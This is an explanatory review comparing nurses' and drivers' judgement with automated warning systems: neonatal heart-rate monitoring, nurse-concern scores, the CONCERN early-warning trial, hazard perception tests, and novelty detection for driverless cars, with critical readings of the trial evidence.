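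The evidence for fewer deaths is good but not overwhelming. The main outcome did not reach statistical significance, and mortality was one of four secondary outcomes. The 95% confidence interval for the relative hazard of death runs from 0.61 to 0.99, so the true benefit could be very small. Staff knew which babies had a visible score and may have watched them more closely for that reason alone. Two of the researchers, including Moorman, held shares in the manufacturer, which supplied the monitors and the software for collecting and managing the data. The University of Virginia's clinical trials office oversaw the database, and an independent statistician analysed the results.

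### Follow-ups, criticism and newer models

Later analyses of the same babies are more favourable. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of heart rate characteristics monitoring to improve survival* cites a fall in deaths after infection from 19.6% to 11.8%, and better survival without neurodevelopmental impairment among babies who had a bacterial infection. These analyses add detail about who benefited, but they are not independent confirmation because they use data from the same trial.

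The developers also list shorter hospital stays among the benefits. In the original results, babies with a visible score spent slightly longer in intensive care (59.6 days against 58.7), a difference that chance could easily explain. The claim of a reduction comes from *Neonatal Intensive Care Unit Length of Stay Reduction*, in which Swanson, King and colleagues later examined three subgroups in the same data. Researchers who look at several subgroups after a trial has ended are more likely to find a difference by chance.

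One criticism, made in the review *Diagnosis and Management of Neonatal Bacterial Sepsis*, is that the index's predictive values depend strongly on a baby's gestational age. Differences in how often babies fall ill would produce this effect even if the monitor worked equally well at every age. Suppose that a given cut-off flags 60% of babies who are about to fall ill and 10% of the others. If 1% of the youngest babies are about to fall ill, about 6% of the alarms in that group are real. If only 0.25% of the older babies are about to fall ill, about 1.5% of their alarms are real. Staff who respond to a given score in the same way for every baby will therefore overtreat some of them.

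The abnormal heart rhythms also wax and wane in the early stages of infection, according to Fairchild, Schelonka and colleagues in *Septicemia mortality reduction in neonates in a heart rate characteristics monitoring trial*. A low score during a lull could wrongly reassure a nurse, so the five-day graph is more useful than the latest score.

Newer machine-learning models combine more of a baby's physiological data with background risk. Designers can put all of this into one model, or use one model for the baby's baseline risk and another for changes in that risk. In a recent comparison, the single model detected more infections an hour before clinicians recognised them, at a similar false alarm rate. Using two models may still suit a ward better, because staff can see whether a baby has been at high risk all along or is getting worse.

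### Nurse and monitor on the same babies

The monitor's signal is usually described as invisible at the bedside, and in practice it is, because nobody can follow the spacing of every heartbeat for every baby on a unit around the clock. But people can perceive the pattern. Obstetricians know a very similar one from the heart traces of babies in distress before birth, and Moorman and colleagues print a 30-minute trace in which the flattened rhythm and the slowings are pronounced. In Firestone's terms, the machine's advantage here is partly one of performance, because it can monitor every baby continuously.

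The nurse uses signs that the heart-rate score leaves out, including skin colour, muscle tone, feeding, the shape of the belly and how the baby behaved the day before. She can also look into why the score has risen. It rises with inflammation in general, so it may respond to bowel disease as well as to sepsis, and someone still has to examine the baby to find the cause. In an example from Moorman and colleagues, the score rose to four times the average risk at about the time the baby began to have mild trouble feeding, and a blood culture then grew *Staphylococcus aureus*. A mild feeding problem or a 2.5% risk is easy to dismiss on its own, but the two together make a better case for a blood test.

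The trial compared staff who had the monitor's score with staff who did not, rather than comparing nurses with the machine. Fewer babies died in the group whose staff had the score. This implies that the score gave staff information they were not already using, or gave it to them sooner. The trial does not show how the monitor would have done without anyone to examine the babies it flagged.

The closest comparison on the same babies seems to be an earlier study by Griffin and colleagues (2007), which Moorman and colleagues cite as showing that the heart-rate index added information to clinical signs. But a list of clinical signs is a poor substitute for a nurse's judgement. The new nurse at the incubator, for example, had noticed two of the signs but lacked that judgement.

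Coggins, Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Sepsis Huddles in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, used hospital records to examine how the signs that prompted staff to investigate a baby related to whether the baby proved to have an infection. Such records can show how often a suspicion is right, but not what share of all infections staff notice, because they include only babies whom somebody already suspected.

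Timing is even harder to compare. Moorman and colleagues point out that nobody can know when an infection began, so researchers usually measure how long before staff took blood or made a diagnosis the monitor gave its warning. A nurse may have started worrying well before then. In another incident that Klein and colleagues describe, a nurse saw fine tremors on one side of a tiny baby and told the nurse in charge that she thought they were seizures. The doctors disagreed, and she did not persuade one of them to order tests until the third night. The baby proved to have a severe bleed in the brain. A study that timed detection from the doctor's order would have recorded the nurse as noticing the problem two nights later than she did.

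A fair test would therefore record nurses' concern as it arises. Every few hours, nurses would rate how worried they were about each baby without seeing the heart-rate score, and researchers would compare the ratings and the scores with later blood cultures. *Predicting Infection in Very Preterm Infants* describes a study that could include these ratings. The researchers plan to follow 440 babies for 28 days, recording a heart-rate score every hour and the temperature of the abdomen and foot every minute. A foot much colder than the abdomen, or warmer than it, is associated with infection. The temperature gap may capture part of what nurses notice when a baby's skin looks mottled or its feet feel cold, and comparing it with the nurses' ratings would show how much of their concern it doesn't capture.

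## Hospital wards: nurses' worry, risk scores and software that reads nurses' behaviour

Most adults on an ordinary hospital ward are not on a continuous heart monitor. A nurse measures their pulse, blood pressure, breathing and temperature every few hours. Hospitals turn each set of readings into an early warning score, which rises as the readings move away from normal. Many hospitals also have a rapid response team, a small group trained in emergencies that ward nurses can call when a patient is getting worse. Nurses often report sensing trouble while the score is still low. Researchers on adult wards have asked nurses to record that worry as it arises, which studies of newborns have mostly not done. Another research team has built software that predicts trouble from how nurses behave.

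### A patient who scores one point

The Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) gives points for five measurements. Suppose that a man recovering from surgery takes metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, and that the same nurse has looked after him for three days:

| Measurement | Usual | Now | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse (beats per minute) | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 145 | 105 | 0 |
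| Breaths per minute | 14 | 20 | 1 |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.8 | 36.2 | 0 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert, but slower to answer | 0 |

His total is 1, which is well below any alarm limit. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) classes a total of 3 or 4 as intermediate risk and anything higher as high risk. But his nurse knows that every line of the table has changed. MEWS uses the same fixed ranges for everyone. Any pulse from 51 to 100 scores no points, so a fall of 30 beats per minute doesn't change his total.

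Hospitals use several versions. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), introduced in 2012, also covers oxygen levels and whether the patient needs extra oxygen. Hospitals across NHS England use its successor, NEWS2. According to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026), NEWS2 leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results, and produces many false alarms. The total score usually determines what staff do next. On an Australian chart described in *When Nurses Worry* (2025), a score of 3 may prompt a nurse to repeat the measurements within an hour, and a score of 8 requires an emergency call.

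These scores do separate sicker patients from healthier ones. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need* (Sebat, Sebat and colleagues, 2026) cites more than eight million published observations of NEWS. Of patients who scored below 5, 0.06% died within 24 hours, compared with 1.78% of those who scored 5 or more. The difference is thirtyfold, but more than 98% of high scores were not followed by a death within a day. Many of those patients will still have needed help.

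### The signs behind a nurse's worry

Some hospitals let a nurse call the rapid response team because of worry alone. To find out what this worry consists of, Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed 18 studies of general wards. They extracted 170 descriptions, merged those that meant the same thing and arrived at 37 signs in ten groups:

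| Group | Signs |
|---|---|
| Breathing | Noisy breathing; shortness of breath; inability to speak in full sentences; use of extra muscles to breathe; need for more oxygen; faster breathing |
| Circulation | Changed skin colour; colour draining away; clamminess; coldness; poor blood flow to the skin; high blood pressure; irregular heartbeat |
| Temperature | Shivering attacks; fever; low temperature |
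| Mental state | Lethargy; confusion; altered consciousness |
| Agitation | Restlessness; anxiety |
| Pain | New pain; increasing pain |
| Lack of progress | Failure to recover as expected; swollen abdomen; nausea; bleeding; dizziness; a fall; low blood sugar |
| What the patient reports | Feeling unwell; a feeling of impending doom |
| The nurse's impression | Changed behaviour; not looking well; a look in the eyes |
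| Knowing without a reason | Gut feeling; knowing that something is wrong |

Several of these signs are vital signs that early warning scores already include, but nurses often mentioned changes too small to raise the score, such as a patient breathing slightly faster than the day before. Their worry therefore comes partly from reading the same measurements more closely, knowing what is usual for the patient. Other signs, such as a grey face or a strange gaze, are not in the scores.

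Five of the studies analysed calls nurses had made to rapid response teams because they were worried. None of these calls fell into the last three groups, although nurses mentioned all three in interviews. Nurses may feel they need a more concrete reason to call. *When Nurses Worry* also reports that nurses sometimes keep their concerns to themselves, which delays help.

Douw and colleagues catalogued the signs that nurses mention, but could not say how often each sign precedes a decline or how often nurses see it in patients who recover without help.

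### Asking nurses to score their worry

Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, measured how well nurses' worry predicts patients' decline. Nurses on two medical and two surgical units at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, with 100 beds in total, rated every patient at the start of each shift and again whenever their view changed. They used a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 or 1 meant the nurse did not think the patient was getting worse and 2 to 4 expressed increasing worry. The researchers collected ratings for 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift), about 93% of those they expected.

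The researchers reviewed all 492 cases in which the nurse gave a score of 3 or 4, or gave a score of 2 and asked a doctor or other prescriber to come to the bedside. For each case, a doctor, an experienced nurse and a third reviewer examined the records without knowing the nurse's score. They judged whether the patient had been getting significantly worse and would have benefited from a doctor's visit. At least two of the three agreed that this was so in 380 cases (77%).

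The researchers also checked whether nurses' worry predicted transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The AUROC was 0.96 with all five levels of the scale and 0.92 with the scale reduced to three. They note that this is higher than for most published early warning scores. Reviewers confirmed 68% of the cases flagged by nurses with less than a year's experience, compared with 79% of those flagged by other nurses.

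### How far the Mayo Clinic result holds

A nurse's worry can help cause the outcome it is meant to predict. When nurses raised a patient's worry score to 2, 3 or 4, they called a doctor or other prescriber in 93% to 98% of cases. Of the scores of 4, 63% were followed within a day by a call to the rapid response team, but this figure partly measures whether nurses act on their own worry. Transfer to intensive care is a better test because someone else has to agree to it, although the nurse's call may still start the process. Cardiac arrest would be a better test still, but there were only seven cases.

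The two measures of accuracy also look very different. Reviewers confirmed 77% of flagged cases, but Romero-Brufau and colleagues reported that only 2.6% of patients with a score of 3 or 4 went to intensive care per patient-day. Both can be true, since a patient may get worse and then recover with treatment on the ward. The 2.6% figure may also be too low, because it assumes a baseline of 0.15% per patient-day, whereas the study's 76 transfers in 31,159 eight-hour shifts work out at about 0.7%. In the study, scores of 3 or 4 were 17.8 times as common before a transfer as at other times. With the higher baseline, about 12% of patients with those scores would have been transferred within a day.

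Reviewers looked only at cases that a nurse had flagged. Nobody counted patients who got worse unnoticed and then recovered, so the share of all declines that nurses caught is unknown. New nurses raised more alarms that reviewers rejected, but for the same reason it is unclear whether they also missed more patients. The difference between new and experienced nurses fits Militello's suggestion, based on interviews with nurses who care for newborns, that much of the skill develops early in a career.

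Timing also makes the comparison with early warning scores unequal. A nurse could raise a score to 4 when a doctor was already arranging the transfer, and it would still count as a correct prediction. Teams that develop software often discard data from the last hours before an event, so that they don't count predictions of something already under way. Also, no one calculated an early warning score for the same patients at the same moments.

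All the nurses worked at one hospital, whose staff the researchers describe as carefully selected and highly trained. On 611 patient-shifts, a second, senior nurse also rated the patient, and the two agreed 93% of the time on whether the patient was getting worse. This figure is weak evidence that nurses worry about the same patients, unless the 611 shifts included unusually many sick ones. At the start of a shift, nurses rated only about 2% of patients as getting worse, and two nurses who each picked 2% at random would agree about 96% of the time.

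### What nurses see and what they send

If worry contains information that vital signs lack, some of it should be visible in what nurses observe. Sebat and colleagues tested this with records from a Californian hospital, where the rapid response nurse had recorded how each patient looked and felt to the touch on arrival. They analysed 4,581 patients, of whom 224 died within 24 hours. Eight observations predicted these deaths:

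- yellow skin
- a need for extra oxygen
- slow return of colour to a fingertip after pressing it
- cold skin
- laboured breathing
- an altered mental state
- dry skin
- grey, blue or mottled skin

Together, the observations had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.704 for NEWS. Four of them alone (mental state, breathing, cold skin and the fingertip test) reached 0.751. Two of the 520 patients with none of those four signs died within a day, compared with 116 of the 857 patients with two or more.

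The comparison favours the observations in two ways. Sebat and colleagues fitted their formula to the same patients on whom they tested it, whereas NEWS used fixed points. And 93% of these patients had a NEWS of at least 5, which limited how well the score could distinguish between them. Somebody had already called the team, so the study can't show that ward nurses see these signs before the vital signs change. It does indicate that a patient's appearance provides information that the usual measurements miss. Pain and sweating, both on Douw and colleagues' list, did not predict death in this group. Some signs that worry nurses may therefore be poor predictors of imminent death, at least among patients who are already very ill.

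Nurses also put some of their concern into messages. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues, 2026) studied about 1.5 million pager messages that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee had sent about ward patients. The researchers trained a neural network to predict from the ten latest messages about each patient whether that patient would have a rapid response call, an unplanned transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. They removed messages from the last three hours before each event so that the network could not just learn to recognise a call for help.

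The researchers compared the network with the Epic Deterioration Index, a risk score built into the hospital's record system. For events within 12 hours, the AUROC was 0.724 for the messages, 0.773 for the index and 0.797 for a model that combined them. With a false alarm rate of about 2%, the index detected 17% of events and the combined model 25%. Adding the messages therefore seems to improve on the index alone, although the margins of error overlap. The researchers ran the combined model only when a new message had arrived, so the two were not tested at exactly the same moments.

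In 54% of events, staff had sent no new message about the patient in the previous six hours, which limits the use of messages as a source of warnings. A rapid response call may also follow directly from a nurse's message, which raises the same problem of circularity as at the Mayo Clinic. But circularity cannot explain the whole result, because the combined model was much better at predicting cardiac arrests (AUROC 0.953 at 12 hours), which do not depend on a staff decision, than rapid response calls (0.731).

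### How CONCERN works

A nurse who worries about a patient usually starts checking more often, and each check leaves a timestamped entry in the electronic record. CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) predicts decline from patterns in these entries. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* explains the reasoning behind it. With paper charts, a worried nurse could circle a reading in red or put a coloured sheet at the front. Nurses still write their concerns into electronic records, such as in comments beside the readings, but colleagues rarely open them.

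The man with a MEWS of 1 shows how the method differs from an early warning score. Ward policy requires a set of readings every six hours, but his nurse is uneasy and takes them every two, sometimes at hours when nurses seldom take readings. She also withholds his next dose of metoprolol because his pulse is 60 instead of the usual 90. His readings remain unremarkable, but *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) gives both the extra checks and the withheld dose as examples of what the software picks up.

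Every hour, CONCERN analyses the previous 24 hours of a patient's record and estimates the risk of decline in the next 24. It combines several models and takes account of factors such as the patient's time on the unit and what day it is. The developers trained it on records from 217,166 hospital stays. Nurses and prescribers see a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name when they log in, and can open a screen that shows which factors produced the result. The system has no audible alarm, and no one is required to act on a red icon.

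The developers also report that CONCERN can warn up to 42 hours earlier than other early warning systems. That figure is hard to interpret without the false alarm rates of CONCERN and the other systems.

### The CONCERN trial

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested whether displaying the icon helps patients. They randomly assigned 74 units in four hospitals in the north-eastern United States to display it or not. The trial ran for a year at each of two hospital groups between October 2020 and October 2022, and the analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays. The table gives the number of patients for whom each event was the first to occur. The hazard ratio compares how quickly the events occurred in the two groups, after adjustment for age, other illnesses and time in intensive care:

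| First event | Icon displayed (33,024 stays) | No icon (27,869 stays) | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Unexpected transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |

The risk of death was 35.6% lower with the icon. The researchers also report an 11.2% shorter stay, but their adjusted ratio of 0.914 and the average stays of 157.9 hours with the icon and 172.7 hours without it both give a reduction of 8.6%. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly.

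NEJM Journal Watch reports death rates of 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, or one death avoided for every 250 patients. These figures are unadjusted, and the group without the icon happened to include 12 intensive care units, compared with 9 in the other group. Applying the adjusted ratio to the 0.95% rate gives about one death avoided for every 300 patients, still a large effect for an on-screen icon.

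Transfers to intensive care rose by a quarter, which may be how the display saved lives. Rossetti and colleagues argue that patients who reach intensive care early are more likely to survive. A transfer can mean both that a patient got worse and that staff noticed in time, so a change in transfers does not by itself show whether a warning system works.

The rise in transfers also makes the death count harder to interpret. If a patient moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there, the analysis recorded only the transfer. The adjusted ratios imply roughly 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers than expected in the group with the icon. Deaths recorded as transfers could explain the whole benefit only if nearly all the additional transferred patients had died, which is unlikely, but they could explain part of it. Comparing all deaths in hospital, including those after a transfer, would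 avoid the problem.

The researchers also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order or moved to comfort care before any of the events. If a red icon led doctors to discuss such orders sooner, the count for the icon group would have left out some dying patients. The trial was large and randomised, so it provides much stronger evidence than the accuracy studies, but the true effect on deaths may be smaller than 35.6%.

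### Alerts that did not save lives

Two earlier trials at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis tested a more conventional method, with disappointing results. The hospital's software used 36 kinds of data from the patient's record, and the most influential were mostly vital signs such as breathing rate, oxygen level and blood pressure. In the first trial, reported in *A Trial of a Real-Time Alert for Clinical Deterioration* (Bailey, Chen and colleagues, 2013), the software sent alerts to the charge nurse, who runs the ward during a shift, on four randomly chosen wards. On four other wards, it recorded alerts but nobody saw them. Charge nurses who received an alert were supposed to assess the patient and contact the doctor.

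The software gave useful predictions. It flagged 41% of the patients who later went to intensive care, typically about a day beforehand, and 15% of the patients it flagged were later admitted there. But about 11% of flagged patients died on the wards that received alerts, compared with 10% on the others. If we ignore the grouping of patients by ward, these numbers are compatible with effects ranging from a 17% reduction in deaths to a 34% increase. A reduction as large as CONCERN's therefore looks unlikely.

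The false alarm rate was also much higher on the wards than in development. In development, the researchers scored each patient once and wrongly flagged 2.4% of those who did not go to intensive care. On the wards, the software recalculated the score whenever new data arrived, so each patient had many chances to cross the alert threshold, and it wrongly flagged 10.4% of those who did not go to intensive care.

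In the second trial, the hospital sent the alerts to a rapid response nurse, who had to respond within 20 minutes. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014) reports on 571 patients who triggered an alert. For half of them, the alert was hidden from the nurse. The death rate was 7.3% with the alerts and 7.7% without, and the rate of transfer to intensive care was 17.8% with them and 18.2% without. Patients whose alerts reached the nurse went home about a day sooner on average. With only 43 deaths, the trial was too small to rule out a reduction in deaths like the one in the CONCERN trial.

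Bailey and colleagues suspected that their alerts failed because they led to nothing definite except a phone call. The second trial added a definite response, but that does not seem to have been enough. The CONCERN trial left staff free to ignore the icon, so a definite response isn't clearly necessary either. Ordinary care may also have left less room for improvement in the second trial. Calls to the rapid response team on those wards had risen from 121 in 2009 to 415 in 2013, and staff called the team for many of the patients whose alerts were hidden.

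Another possible reason is that the Barnes-Jewish alerts gave the nurse who received them little new information, since they reported what other nurses had just measured. CONCERN also draws on what nurses already know, but it shows the result to doctors as well, who may not have realised that a nurse was worried. No trial has tested this explanation by sending the same score to different people.

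CONCERN and the heart-rate monitor for premature babies both have a constantly visible display, but such a display does not guarantee success. *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021) describes a planned trial of one on wards for heart patients, involving several of the developers of the babies' monitor. The completed trial found no improvement in outcomes, but staff had moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with the display, which weakened the comparison.

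The wider evidence is mixed. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) cites a Cochrane review that found no consistent benefit for patients when hospitals combined early warning scores with rapid response teams. A Korean study, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026), gives more favourable evidence for newer software. Among 2,906 patients who triggered an alert, 1.06% of those whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.07% of the rest. But staff chose which alerts to act on, so the two groups may have differed from the start. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (2026) describes a randomised trial that would avoid this weakness.

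### Adding nurses' behaviour to vital signs

The CONCERN trial tested the software, the display and the staff training together, so it can't show how much nurses' behaviour contributes to the prediction. Wan and colleagues isolated that contribution using the records of 63,285 intensive care patients at 208 American hospitals. Of these patients, 5.4% died or had a cardiac arrest. For each patient, they used data from a window that ended 12 hours before the event or discharge. They compared MEWS with a model that used only how often nurses had recorded each kind of observation, and with a model that used both.

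Their main measure was the F-measure, the same kind of score as the F1 in the railway tests. With H for the hit rate and P for the positive predictive value:

F = 2HP / (H + P)

| Model | Hit rate | Positive predictive value | F-measure | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEWS | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Frequency of nurses' observations | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.71 |

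How often nurses checked patients predicted death or cardiac arrest about as well as the readings did, and combining the two worked better. MEWS alone gave about seven false alarms for each real one. Adding the frequency of checks reduced that to about three, but the combined model still missed 72% of the patients who died or had a cardiac arrest.

Part of the improvement over MEWS may come from Wan and colleagues fitting the other two models to the data, while MEWS uses fixed points. They also compared patients approaching death with patients approaching discharge, whom nurses naturally check less often. A model on a working ward would have to distinguish patients who are about to get worse from others who are still quite ill.

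The number of observations is also an imperfect measure of worry. Patients who died or had a cardiac arrest averaged 37.5 heart rate readings, compared with 24.7 for the others, but a doctor's order or a unit's routine can also produce extra readings. The model was much simpler than CONCERN, which also uses the time of day and the day of the week. When Wan and colleagues looked for characteristic patterns in how observations rose and fell over time, the F-measure dropped to 0.06.

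### How the signal could fade

CONCERN can flag a patient whose illness nobody has identified, because it responds when an uneasy nurse checks on the patient more often, even if she doesn't know why she is uneasy. The software can therefore respond to an unfamiliar hazard, but only if a nurse has noticed something first. Rossetti acknowledged in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system "would not work without the decisions and expert opinions" of nurses. Its success is evidence that hospitals can make better use of what nurses notice, but little evidence about whether software could take over the noticing.

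Automatic charting could weaken the signal even if nurses remain just as attentive. Suppose the man in the example wears a sensor that adds a set of readings to his record every five minutes, or 288 a day. His nurse's 12 sets bring the total to 300, while a patient with the same sensor and the usual four sets from nurses has 292, so a threefold difference shrinks to about 3%. Developers could restore the difference by counting only the readings that nurses take themselves, as long as the record identifies them. But nurses may also take fewer readings once a sensor does it for them. In *You Can't Be With Your Patients All the Time* (2026), nurses who used wearable monitors valued being able to follow patients' vital signs from elsewhere on the ward. That may well help patients, but the record might not show when a nurse checks a screen.

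Staff shortages could have a similar effect. A nurse with too many patients may have time only for the four required checks, and the record of a patient she is worried about will then look much like a stable patient's. CONCERN would therefore be least informative on the shifts when patients most need additional monitoring. However, the trial found a benefit even though it took place during the pandemic, when many hospitals were short of staff, so ordinary shortages do not seem to remove the signal completely.

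The display could also change the behaviour it depends on. If a green icon reassures a nurse and she checks the patient less often, the drop in checks will help keep the icon green. A red icon could likewise prompt more checks, which would help keep it red. The developers anticipated that nurses' charting might change in response to the tool, and originally allowed for a new version of the model every three months. After an interim analysis at the first hospital group, they decided that no update was needed and kept the same version throughout. The software also sends an automatic email if the amount of data departs from past levels. That should reveal a sudden change, such as a lost connection, but it may miss a gradual change in what the same number of entries means.

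If the behavioural signal faded, software that also used vital signs, as Wan and colleagues' did, would still have some information. Hospitals could also ask nurses directly for a 0-to-4 worry score. Nurses have to enter it deliberately, so automatic charting would not obscure it. Romero-Brufau and colleagues suggest using their scale alongside an early warning score, with some requirement for the team to meet at the patient's bedside. This would take nurses extra time every shift, and they would have to be willing to record worries they cannot explain.

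## Roads: hazards that fit no known category

The CONCERN software relies on nurses' unease, but a driverless car's software has to notice trouble by itself. It works in an open environment, where the thing in the lane may be a kangaroo, a mattress or a cloud of smoke. Researchers also have two kinds of evidence about roads that are scarce for railways and ships. Some governments test how well learner drivers anticipate danger, and driverless taxis have covered enough miles for researchers to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers.

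### What hazard perception tests measure

Britain added a hazard perception test to its driving theory test in the early 2000s. According to TRL's *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips*, research had shown that new drivers crash less as they gain experience, and that hazard perception is one of the skills they can improve during that time. Raftery and Wundersitz (2026) reviewed the evidence on these tests in *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests*, written for Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand transport agencies.

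In the usual test, a candidate watches video from a driver's viewpoint and clicks when they notice a hazard that might force the car to brake or turn. In the British version, a scoring window opens when the hazard first becomes identifiable and closes when a response would come too late. The window has five segments. A click in the first earns five points, one in the last earns one point, and one outside the window earns nothing.

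How soon a candidate clicks depends on how much evidence of danger they require, as well as on how well they can tell hazards from non-hazards. Raftery and Wundersitz cite studies in which people who rated a clip as less risky also responded later, and in which experienced drivers tended to rate clips as more hazardous than novices did. Experienced drivers may therefore click sooner partly because they need less evidence. A click also doesn't show what the candidate was reacting to.

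A newer version, the hazard prediction test, avoids both problems. The screen goes black just as the hazard becomes identifiable, and the candidate says what happens next. The cut must come late enough to show the cues but before the answer is obvious. The screen goes black rather than freezing because novices can search a frozen picture at leisure and do as well as experts. The test measures projection, the third of Endsley's levels. Unlike the train drivers who interpreted still images, the candidates predict events whose outcome the examiner knows.

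In most studies, experienced drivers do better than novices on both reaction-time and prediction tests, but the two studies that compared the tests directly got different results. Ventsislavova and colleagues used 30 clips from Spain, China and Britain, and found a benefit of experience only when drivers had to predict. Crundall and colleagues used a ten-minute animated drive with ten hazards and found a benefit on both tests, with the larger effect on reaction time. Studies also define the two groups very differently. One counted drivers with almost eight years' experience as novices, while another counted drivers with one year as experienced. Test designers also tend to select clips on which experienced drivers beat novices, so part of the measured difference comes from the choice of clips.

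Better performance on hazard perception tests is linked to modestly fewer crashes. Wells and colleagues surveyed new British drivers during the years when the test was introduced. After allowing for age, sex and driving experience, they found that drivers who had passed it reported 3% fewer first-year crashes of the kind that better hazard perception might have prevented and for which the driver accepted some blame. The highest scorers had 4.5% fewer such crashes than the lowest scorers who passed. Only about half of the drivers answered the first questionnaire. Boufous and colleagues studied 20,822 young drivers in New South Wales and found a clear difference in crash risk only for those who had failed the test at least twice. Austroads' *Understanding hazard perception key to improving novice driver safety* (2026) suggests using repeated failures to identify drivers who need more support.

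In a randomised trial by Horswill and colleagues, drivers who completed six weekly online training sessions braked hard less often afterwards and spent less time speeding. Thomas and colleagues tested a shorter programme on newly licensed Californian teenagers. It improved their hazard perception scores but did not reduce crashes overall in the following year. Trained young men did crash less than untrained ones.

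These small effects suggest that anticipation explains only a little of the difference between drivers who crash and those who don't. People also crash because they speed, drink, get tired or look at a phone, and sometimes because another driver hits them. The tests leave out almost all unfamiliar hazards, because they contain only what somebody filmed or thought to animate.

### How a detector misses or misnames a new object

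A typical object detector proposes boxes in the camera picture, scores each box for every class it has learned, and discards those with no high score. Suppose its classes are pedestrian, cyclist and car, and a kangaroo stands in the road. If all three scores are low, the rest of the car's software receives no sign of the animal. If the upright shape produces a high pedestrian score, the car treats the kangaroo as a pedestrian and may predict that it will walk instead of jump.

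Missing an animal is usually worse than mislabelling it, because the car may still brake if the label is wrong. Training can make a miss more likely because people who label training pictures usually mark only the classes on their list, so the network learns to treat everything else as background. Lidar offers some protection because it can detect a solid shape without classifying it. Engineers at Hengelo tried this approach on a stationary train.

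In *2COOOL*, AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2025) call the underlying problem a "closed-world assumption", the expectation that a vehicle will meet only things that resemble its training data. To drop this assumption, engineers need software that can signal when something is unfamiliar.

### Confidence, energy and distance

The simplest signal is low confidence. A classifier converts its raw class scores into percentages that add up to 100, and designers can have it flag any object whose top percentage is low. But these percentages depend only on the differences between the scores, so an object that fits every class badly can still receive a very high percentage for the class it fits least badly.

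An energy score uses the size of the raw scores as well. With raw scores s₁ to sₙ for the n classes,

E = −ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ)

The energy is low when at least one raw score is high, and it rises when all of them are low. The table shows invented scores for a person and a kangaroo:

| Object | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Car | Confidence in "pedestrian" | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10 | 2 | 1 | 99.95% | −10.0 |
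| Kangaroo | 3 | −5 | −6 | 99.95% | −3.0 |

The kangaroo's scores are all seven points lower than the person's, so the differences between class scores are the same, and therefore so is the confidence. A confidence limit cannot separate the two, but an energy limit of −6 flags the kangaroo and accepts the person. The energy limit fails if the network gives the kangaroo a pedestrian score of 10, and ordinary training does nothing to prevent that.

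A third method uses features, the long list of numbers a network converts a picture into before it produces class scores. Pictures of similar things usually get similar lists, so the software can measure how far a new object's features lie from those of the training examples and flag anything beyond a set distance. AlShami and colleagues describe a related method by Amini and colleagues, who added a network that learns to compress and reconstruct driving scenes to their driving software and used it to flag scenes unlike any in training.

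Distance from the training data is also an imperfect guide to danger. The first snow on a familiar street may be farther from that data than a grey mattress on grey tarmac, though the mattress may be the greater hazard.

### Describing a hazard in words

With a vision-language model, designers can describe a danger in words instead of supplying examples of it. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a sentence. They wrote descriptions of seven kinds of hazard, such as animals and road debris, and a general one such as "a driving hazard on the road". They paired each with a description of normal driving. The system raises an alarm when a hazard description outscores the normal one by more than a set margin.

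They tested it on COOOL (Challenge of Out-of-Label), a collection of just over 200 dashcam videos of surprises such as kangaroos, wild boar, smoke and plastic bags blowing across the road. Many of these hazards occupy less than 50 by 50 pixels, or are hard to make out, when the driver begins to react. Greer and colleagues added ordinary driving footage so that they could count false alarms. The table shows the results for whole clips under three rules, with d′ calculated from their percentages:

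| Alarm rule | Hazard clips flagged | Ordinary clips flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the seven specific descriptions matches | 96% | 66% | 1.3 |
| Any description matches, including the general one | 99% | 66% | 1.9 |
| The general description and a specific one both match | 92% | 30% | 1.9 |

The last rule has about the same d′ as the second. It gives fewer false alarms because it is stricter, not because it separates danger from normality any better. A false alarm in 30% of ordinary clips is still far too many for automatic braking. If each clip lasted half a minute, the car would give at least 36 false alarms an hour. Greer and colleagues also chose the alarm margins using the hazard clips on which they reported results, so the rules would probably perform worse on new roads.

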